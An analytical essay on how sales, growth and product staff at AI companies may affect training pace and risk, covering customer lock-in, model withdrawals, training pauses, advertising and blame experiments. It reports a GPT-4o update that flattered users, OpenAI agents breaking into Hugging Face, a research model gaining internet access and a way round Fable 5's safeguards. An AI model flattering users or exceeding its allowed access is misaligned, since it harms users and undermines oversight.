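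Customers' needs can also become training goals. Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* describes an engineer who builds practice tasks for Claude based on office work, including financial models. Claude attempts a task, a scoring system rates the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The engineer uses real organisational data to make the tasks realistic and works with product teams so that training matches the features they release.

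Suppose a bank complains that Claude makes mistakes in long spreadsheets. The account executive tells a product manager, who asks a capabilities engineer for better results, and the next model improves. The complaint has directly affected training. But the account executive passed on one complaint among many, and the engineer might already have known about the problem. Training a model to handle spreadsheets may also be less worrying than training it to work alone for days, unless the first helps it do the second.

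A coding agent can speed up research because the company's own researchers use it. Anthropic's product manager for Claude Code works with "internal users" as well as customers, and OpenAI's Codex Core Agent team lists accelerating research among its responsibilities. If a better tool lets researchers set up experiments faster, it speeds up work on the next model even before any customer has paid for the tool. The effect is smaller when researchers are waiting for chips. But if a company plans to use AI to build better AI, as Anthropic does, the people who improve its coding agent are helping to carry out that plan.

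Job titles and departments are a poor guide to who steers training. Anthropic lists the Claude Code model performance job under product management, support and operations, although the person in it helps define researchers' goals. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Research* job sounds closer to training, but it mostly involves finding research that could become a product, as Anthropic says Claude Code did. Judged by whether the work steers training, the coding-agent product manager is partly capabilities staff, the growth product manager occasionally is, and the account executive hardly ever is.

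### How near to the harm are they?

Commercial staff may be closer to harm than they seem because of the choices they make. An account executive at Anthropic chooses which customers to pursue and turns successful deals into examples for others to copy, so one sale to an asset manager might lead colleagues to make ten more. If a customer later misuses the model, the person who persuaded them to buy it may be closer to the harm than the engineer who trained it. OpenAI's banking salespeople, however, work with compliance and risk teams, which makes them less free to choose than they might appear.

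Growth staff can affect the whole company. OpenAI's self-serve growth lead, for example, has some influence over spending because the job includes explaining progress, trade-offs and investment needs to executives. A successful launch can also lead rivals to move faster, as ChatGPT's may have done, although product staff share responsibility for that launch with researchers and executives.

In the first version of its guide, in 2023, 80,000 Hours guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising jobs were "somewhat likely to be harmful" because they add to hype and speed. It also thought that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. On that view, a head of marketing could do more damage than a junior researcher. Although this is only a guess, it is a reason not to rank people by how technical their work is.

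Commercial staff are arguably further from training than capabilities staff because somebody else decides how the revenue is spent. The same sale could pay for a larger training run, more safety research or a reserve that lets the company wait. An account executive can't choose between these, and may not hear about the choice until long afterwards. The growth product manager is in much the same position with the money, though not with users' data.

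Executives decide whether to spend revenue on training, which is a good reason to blame them more, but it excuses the account executive less when the executives' decision is easy to predict. An account executive whose company has announced its plans and signed contracts for years of computing power has a fairly good idea of how the money will be spent, unlike someone who gives money to a stranger. They have no vote on the next training run, but they should expect it.

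## Products in use: whether customer dependence makes slowing down harder

Growth and sales staff might add to AI risk by making customers dependent on their company's products, even if the company spent none of the revenue they bring in on training. This argument works only if the staff create dependence that would not have arisen anyway, and if that dependence makes companies or governments less willing to withdraw a model or pause training.

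Customers can depend on a particular model, on the company that makes it, or on AI in general. Suppose a bank has tuned its loan software to one version of Claude. If Anthropic withdrew that version, the bank might recover within days by switching to another Claude model. If Anthropic withdrew all its models, the bank would have to switch to a rival's, which could take months. Only a government order withdrawing every company's models could leave the bank without one. A pause in training would not remove any model the bank already uses, but the bank would have to wait longer for a better one.

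### How many users stay with a model

Some of the best public data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. *State of AI* (2026), whose authors include staff of the investment firm a16z, analyses 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) that passed through the service. The study groups users by the month they first tried a model and counts how many are still active later. Most groups shrank quickly. Two of the most loyal were those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, with about 40% of each still using the model five months later. Other models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no loyal group.

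The study attributes retention to a lock-in effect, in which the first model able to do a difficult job gets built into people's software and is rarely worth the trouble of replacing. But people also keep using a model because they like it, and retention figures can't separate the two reasons. The figures may also understate how many users stay with a company, because someone who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model counts as having left. However, a developer on OpenRouter can often switch by changing a model's name in a line of code, and so is probably much freer to leave than a bank is.

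Many of them don't use that freedom. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that, in OpenRouter data up to April 2026, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the median application sent all its tokens to a single model. Developers who use one model at a time could still replace it every few months.

### What makes leaving expensive

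Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can store facts from earlier conversations. To switch to a rival, someone who has spent a year telling a chatbot about their work and health would have to copy that information over or start again. A growth product manager who persuades more users to turn on this memory makes it harder for them to leave, even if they are glad to have it.

For a company, most of the cost of switching models is in redoing the work around the model. A bank has to connect the model to customer records, write instructions that suit the way it behaves, test the results, and get its risk officers to approve them. Suppose repeating this work for a rival's model would take ten engineers three months and cost $600,000. If the bank pays $5 million a year for its current model, the rival could offset that cost within a year by charging 12% less. The cost is enough to discourage a casual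 switch, but the bank could move if it had to. If its current model were suddenly withdrawn, the three-month delay would matter more than the money.

### What customers have promised to buy

Anthropic's customers have made few long-term commitments. Kahn reports from the company's share filing that businesses that pay by use supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many contracts let the customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice. An analyst at Morningstar calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises customers to resist long contracts so that they don't get locked in.

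Some customers are already looking elsewhere. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). About half of the 500 biggest US companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but according to Fried their spending on Claude was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Spending is an imperfect measure of dependence, though, since a company may spend little on a service it can't do without.

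Sacra, an investment research site, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total. This doesn't show that few customers left, because higher spending by those who stayed can offset many departures. If ten customers each paid $1 million, five left, and each of the other five now paid $18 million, retention would still be 900%.

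Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend and can't be cancelled. An account executive who negotiates one of these contracts is deliberately making it harder for the customer to leave. The contracts may also give customers more say over the company. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, and its executives would presumably listen if one of them asked to keep a model available.

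### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

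OpenAI gave in within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first let subscribers choose GPT-4o again, then announced on 12 August that all paying users would have it by default. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reports.

Users' dependence on GPT-4o led OpenAI to reverse its decision to remove the model. But OpenAI had only been replacing an old product with a new one, so it gave up little by changing its mind. It might have kept to its decision if it had removed GPT-4o because it thought the model was dangerous. The reversal was also temporary, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

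Growth staff were only partly responsible for this attachment. Users missed GPT-4o's warmth, which capabilities staff shape in training. But growth staff can help keep an old model available by getting more people to use it. Roth reports in *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* that Altman said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models.

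The users who cancelled were attached to GPT-4o but could still take their money elsewhere, which probably made their protest more effective.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

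The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute to see when it would stop responding, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). He received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, instead.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow flaw should not be a reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". People concerned about lock-in worry about this kind of argument because it treats a model's popularity as a reason to leave it in place. Anthropic's main argument, however, was that other companies' models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

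Neither argument prevented the withdrawal. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them. Customers may have complained to officials, but the published reasons for restoring the models concern security.

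Customers seem to have coped well with the withdrawal of Fable 5. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used the model during its first three days. Hua identified which model they used for their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from a line that Claude Code can add to them. Before the withdrawal, 82.3% of these developers' pull requests named Fable 5. During the withdrawal, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

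Their output did not fall during the withdrawal. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was withdrawn and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero.

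However, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, but not that it was as good as what Fable 5 would have written. Also, Hua could identify only Claude models, so the percentages leave out work that developers moved to a rival's tool.

Many developers did not go back to Fable 5. In the two weeks after its return, it appeared in only 26.9% of their pull requests. They may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, but Fable 5 had also become less convenient. The new filter blocked more harmless coding requests, and after 7 July most subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits.

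This was an easy test, because few people can come to depend on a model in three days and the same company offered a similar one. The events show that a government can withdraw a popular new model within hours without stopping its users' work. Withdrawing Opus 4.8 and every other Claude model at the same time would have been much harder on a bank that had built its loan processing around them.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

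OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without taking a product away from anyone. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might cross its "Critical" threshold for dangerous hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives these as the reasons OpenAI slowed its work, including by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

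In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

Customers had little reason to object to either pause, since they could keep using the models OpenAI had already released. Some had to wait longer for Astra because OpenAI also slowed its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). There is no sign that customers' dependence prevented or shortened the pauses, although two weeks may be too short to tell. Customers might care much more if a company went a year without a better model.

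OpenAI has also made it easier for staff to stop training. Fortune (2026) reports that when an automatic monitor raises an alert about a run, staff must pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A company could pause training several times a month without its customers noticing, but if it withdrew a product as readily, they would soon stop relying on it.

Financial pressure did not prevent OpenAI's August pause either. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had many customers and investors, so their different decisions probably had more to do with how each judged its own safety. OpenAI also had to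 explain a recent break-in.

### When customers can leave easily

Weak lock-in makes it easier to withdraw a model, but it can make a long pause in training more expensive for a company acting alone. If customers can move to whoever has the best model, a company that stops improving its own will lose them. If a rival releases a better model during a six-month pause, a company that loses 2% of its customers each month would keep 89% of them, while one that loses 10% a month would keep 53%.

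Anthropic's revenue grew by a little under half in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because customers disliked several recent Claude models and were impressed by Astra. OpenAI therefore seems to have done well in the same quarter as its two pauses, which suggests that short pauses did its business little harm. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. If every company paused, customers would have no better model to switch to.

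Long contracts could make it easier for a company to pause training while its competitors continue. An account executive who persuades a bank to commit to a minimum spend for five years makes it harder for the company to withdraw the models the bank uses. But the company can also count on the bank's money during a pause of a few months, which matters if it has fixed payments for computing. Its leaders could instead spend the money on training faster. A growth manager whose users can leave at any time creates less dependence, but gives the company more reason to release the next model quickly.

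## Case reports: how commercial goals have shaped releases

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT because it had done well with users, even though some of the company's own testers disliked it. This is the best-documented case of deployment pressure at a frontier AI company, but the release mostly harmed users and probably did little to speed up training. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 probably did speed up training, but OpenAI seems to have been thinking more about rivals than about revenue.

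Cases like these can show that commercial goals changed a decision, and sometimes how, but not how often this happens. Journalists investigate launches that went wrong, and companies publicise the ones they delayed for safety. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and only the one in April 2025 became a scandal. Reporters also rarely find out who argued for what. The main reports on these decisions name chief executives, product leaders and a few researchers, but no account executives.

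### ChatGPT and the race that followed

In mid-November 2022 an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks, as Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023). This confused some of them, because they had spent the year working towards the release of GPT-4. According to Willison's summary of the article, the main motive was to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

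It isn't clear who made the decision. According to a history of ChatGPT from The Verge, reproduced by Techyes (2024), John Schulman, a researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made the final call. Both accounts could be true, since an executive may have announced a date that Schulman had chosen. Product staff were also involved. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Nick Turley had joined that summer to help develop products that would make money. Before the launch, Turley emailed every early tester daily to ask how they were getting on.

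Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a commercial success. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. It reached a million users within five days. Many other employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched. Because ChatGPT was free and expectations were so low, raising money can't have been much of the reason for releasing it, so the pressure probably came from competition.

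ChatGPT's launch put similar pressure on other companies. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* recounts that Google declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, while Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and Chinese companies began building chatbots. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

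Companies can race to release chatbots without racing to train better models. Google already had language models, so its code red may at first have done more to get them released than to improve them. In the short run, the launch of ChatGPT took computing power away from OpenAI's other projects, because engineers needed it to keep ChatGPT running. Microsoft's $10 billion is better evidence of faster training, since OpenAI could spend it on compute. Paul Christiano and his critic both took into account that some of this investment would have arrived later anyway, and still thought the launch had sped up AI by weeks.

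Anthropic also had a chatbot in 2022, an early version of Claude, and chose not to release it. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, contrasted the two companies in a paper she co-wrote in 2023. She and her co-authors thought Anthropic had shown it was serious about safety, at a real cost to itself, by not adding to the hype about AI and by waiting until another company released something similar.

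Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 may have delayed the race by some months. OpenAI started it anyway, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first in what became a huge market. Someone who sells Claude today can fairly cite this as a time when the company put safety ahead of sales. But the same choice would be much harder now. Anthropic made its first commercial sales only in 2023, so in 2022 it had no customers asking for the product and no sales team with targets to meet.

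### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

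The new version passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and did well in A/B tests with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' response was good, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, and complaints began right away. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

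The New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail about the good test results. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The share of users who return daily or weekly had become an important measure for Turley, who oversaw the update, and for the product team. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, warned that the new version was too inclined to flatter people and keep them talking. Both accounts indicate that OpenAI gave the test results more weight than such warnings.

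The flattering version of GPT-4o is the clearest case of commercial goals affecting a release. People who train models chose the signals that made it flattering, and the people who objected also work on the model's behaviour, so the case doesn't fit well with the idea that commercial staff push and technical staff resist. It is unclear from either account who made the final decision or whether Turley argued for it.

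Product staff had their biggest influence in early 2023, when OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalls that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By 2025, usage was one of the measures OpenAI used to choose between models. A growth manager who helps set a goal like this can affect a release without attending the meeting about it, and may be more responsible for the result than a colleague who only reports that month's figures.

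The harm to users was serious, but it's hard to say how much came from this decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But the flattering update was available for only a few days, so most of the harm must have involved other versions. One was probably the March version that OpenAI restored, which Sam Altman later admitted was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

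Researchers at OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but the result is still awkward for a team whose success depends on people coming back.

The update probably did very little for frontier training, because it changed the personality of an existing model and any extra revenue from a few days of higher use would have been tiny. It is more worrying as evidence of how a company makes decisions. OpenAI gave the user figures more weight than its testers' doubts about flattery, which could not block a launch. It did not override a failed safety test, and its tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could block a launch. But if a model is misaligned, testers' doubts might be the only warning anyone gets.

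OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures look good. But in October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is the most direct evidence of a product leader pressing for growth, although the reporters don't describe anyone skipping a safety test for it.

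### Does gradual release help society adapt?

OpenAI has long argued that releasing products early makes AI safer. If a company kept its models secret until they were extremely powerful, the public would encounter them all at once, without suitable laws, habits or defences. Gradual releases let schools, employers and governments learn from weaker models, when mistakes do less harm. They also help the developer find problems its tests missed. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that for subtle problems, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users".

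The update partly supports this argument. The small group in the A/B test liked the flattering version, while the wider public spotted the problem within two days, and OpenAI then sped up its work on tests for sycophancy. But OpenAI's own testers had noticed the problem before the release, and Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have learned that chatbots flatter people without releasing the update to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI was also able to withdraw the update in about a day, but withdrawing a model would not undo the harm if it had already helped somebody make a weapon.

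The launch of ChatGPT is a harder test of the argument, because releasing a product early can also shorten the time society has to adapt. Without ChatGPT, people would probably have learned the same things from GPT-4 in March 2023, so the launch gave them about three and a half more months to adapt. If it also brought dangerous models forward by one to 16 weeks, as Christiano and his critic guessed, society may have gained a few months overall or nothing.

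The timing of those months matters too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are far more useful for that research, so an extra year now could greatly reduce the risk. If so, gaining a few months of early experience with ChatGPT would not make up for losing even a few weeks later on.

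Commercial staff can use the gradual-release argument to defend a launch that teaches people something about AI, but it is a much weaker defence of the work that follows. A growth manager who persuades weekly ChatGPT users to open it every day does little to help society adapt.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers to adults in the US using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that the company would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

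Senior commercial leaders made the public case for ads in ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, signed the announcement. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, defended the decision at Davos a few days later, saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit everyone, not only people who could pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) also describes the ads as part of an effort to find new revenue before a possible share offering. Two years earlier, Altman had called advertising a "last resort", as Tangermann notes in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*.

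Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on 9 February, the week ChatGPT's ad tests began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the date, and DT Next reprints Hitzig's New York Times essay about the resignation. Others also publicly left AI companies that week.

Hitzig objects to advertising in ChatGPT because advertisers could use what people have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs to manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. People disclosed these things partly because they thought ChatGPT had no hidden motive. She doesn't think advertising is immoral, and accepts that it can fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules, but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates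 strong incentives to override its own rules". She points out that Facebook gradually weakened its early privacy promises as advertising rewarded it for keeping people's attention. As one alternative, she suggests charging businesses more and using the money to make access cheaper for everyone else.

The harm she predicted is hard to check from outside. In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. But people who don't notice that they are being manipulated have no reason to lose trust. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* says ads could appear inside the chatbot's answers, and cites Simo's suggestion that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions. Letting users do so would be compatible with OpenAI's promise if the company kept ads clearly separate from ordinary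 answers.

In August 2026, less than 200 days after their launch, ChatGPT ads had an annualized run rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate was $2 billion by late November and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, which may have raised it only briefly (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its business.

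A dollar of advertising revenue may nevertheless pay for more training than a dollar from a bank. In the earlier example, OpenAI spent $3 million of the bank's $5 million on serving it. OpenAI already pays to serve its free users, so showing them ads adds little to its costs, and most of $5 million in advertising revenue could be left for training. OpenAI also says the ads will let it loosen the limits on free use, and any money it spends on that will not go to training. Still, for each dollar they bring in, people who sell ads in ChatGPT may contribute more to training new models than people who sell the models themselves. Hitzig's essay is about harm to users, but advertising could add to the risk from frontier training even if OpenAI keeps every promise it has made to users.

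### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards, such as protection against theft, that a model would need at each level of dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. It also lists stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

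Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results were. Second, governments had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

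The company also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). This is close to the argument that a careful company must stay at the front to have any influence. It makes sense if the company's lead makes other developers more careful, but pausing could be safer if the lead mainly makes them hurry.

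Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. He thinks blaming competitive pressure leaves a lot out but is not wrong. Anthropic partly agrees, since it mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes.

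Competition could mean losing customers or losing influence over how other companies build AI. Anthropic's argument depends on influence, but the company needs customers to pay for the models that give it influence, so the two are hard to separate. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, explained the change to TIME, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). None of these accounts describes pressure from sales or growth staff. At most, one can infer that their success had given the company more to lose from a pause.

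Anthropic adopted the new policy while no pause was in effect and before its models had reached the higher levels, where the old rules would have been hardest to meet. The change could speed up future training if the company would otherwise have kept its promise and stopped. But a company that drops a promise when it looks too expensive might have dropped it later anyway, so the old policy may never have been a strong constraint.

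### Decisions to wait

Companies have sometimes given up business or delayed work for safety. In 2020 some OpenAI employees worried about Replika, a customer that used the company's technology to run companion chatbots. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, and a policy researcher found that OpenAI's technology sometimes gave disturbing advice about suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations with adults. By then OpenAI had a mass-market product, and many of its users had complained that a safer model was cold.

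OpenAI badly needed revenue, yet its two pauses in 2026 and its slower release of Astra delayed training or a product. Anthropic made a bigger change on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

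Anthropic's delay counts against the idea that a company with investors and big customers can't slow down alone. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days before it announced the delay. Its share price rose by 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had other causes, but investors didn't panic. The delay also weakens Anthropic's own argument from February. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was willing to lose that time without waiting for the others.

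In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Six weeks is also short given that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

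The six-week delay is far larger than any effect a salesperson has on the timing of training. On the earlier estimate for 2026, $10 million of sales brings training forward by about 23 minutes. At that rate, making up six weeks would take about $26 billion of sales, more than Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. The comparison is rough, because research can continue while a training run waits, and the company can use the delay to prepare a better run. But it suggests that a chief executive has far more control over the pace of training than an account executive does.

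## Experiments and expert surveys on blame for indirect harm

People tend to blame someone less for a harm if somebody else carries it out. If they judge staff at AI companies the same way, they will blame an account executive less than a researcher who contributes just as much to training. But this leniency often disappears when people compare direct and indirect harm side by side, so it is weak evidence that the account executive deserves less blame.

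### Harm done through someone else

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with 150 people based on this case. Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a pill from $3 to $9. Others read about a company that sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15.

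Participants rated how unethical the first company had been, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.9 for raising the price and 5.1 for selling the drug, although patients paid more after the sale. A third group saw both versions and thought the sale was slightly worse. Two more experiments, about toxic waste on building land and pollution from a power plant, showed the same reversal.

People might be lenient because they assume the first company didn't know what the buyer would do, or couldn't control it. To test this, Paharia and colleagues wrote four versions in which the price always rose to $9. They gave 518 people in Kentucky one version each and asked 43 people in Massachusetts to rate all four.

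| What the company did | Rating by people who read one version | Rating by people who read all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

An account executive, who can predict their employer's spending but not control it, is most like the company in the third row. People who read only that version were more lenient than those who read only about a direct price rise. People who could compare the versions rated the two almost equally, though with only 43 participants a small difference could have gone undetected. The company in the story also knew that patients would pay more, while an account executive knows only that training might lead to harm.

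The order in which people hear the facts also affects their judgment. In another experiment, some participants considered whether the company had sold the drug to avoid bad press before they rated its conduct, and others considered this afterwards. The first group judged the company more harshly, with an average rating of 5.4 compared with 4.4. Someone who hears about an account executive's commission before judging their conduct might likewise be harsher.

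### Experiments with real money

In an experiment in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), one player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it to an intermediary. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. The 64 participants took an average of $5.22 from a first player who kept the whole $10, but $4.30 from one who sold the right for $10. The poorer player got nothing in both cases, since an intermediary who had paid $10 had nothing left to share.

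Participants who had sold the right themselves were especially lenient towards others who did. People who work in sales might also be easier on one another than outsiders would be. But in a related game, where the first player could let an intermediary take money from the poorer player, Coffman found no clear reduction in punishment.

Acting through someone else can also reduce the credit people get for doing good. In a separate study, Coffman found that people rewarded a donor less when the description made the charity's role more obvious, by saying that the donor gave money to a charity that buys mosquito nets for pregnant women rather than that the donor bought the nets. An account executive who says their sales pay for safety research might therefore get less credit than a safety researcher, even if both do equal good.

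*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied what happens when someone hands over a decision. In the main experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a partner and 1 each to the other two players. They could also let the partner choose between these splits. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

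First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they let the partner choose and the partner was unfair, they lost only 1.31, while the partner lost 3.96. In another version, first players who left the choice to a die lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair. Participants also used delegation to avoid punishment. When somebody could punish them, 56% of first players handed over the decision, compared with 17% when nobody could.

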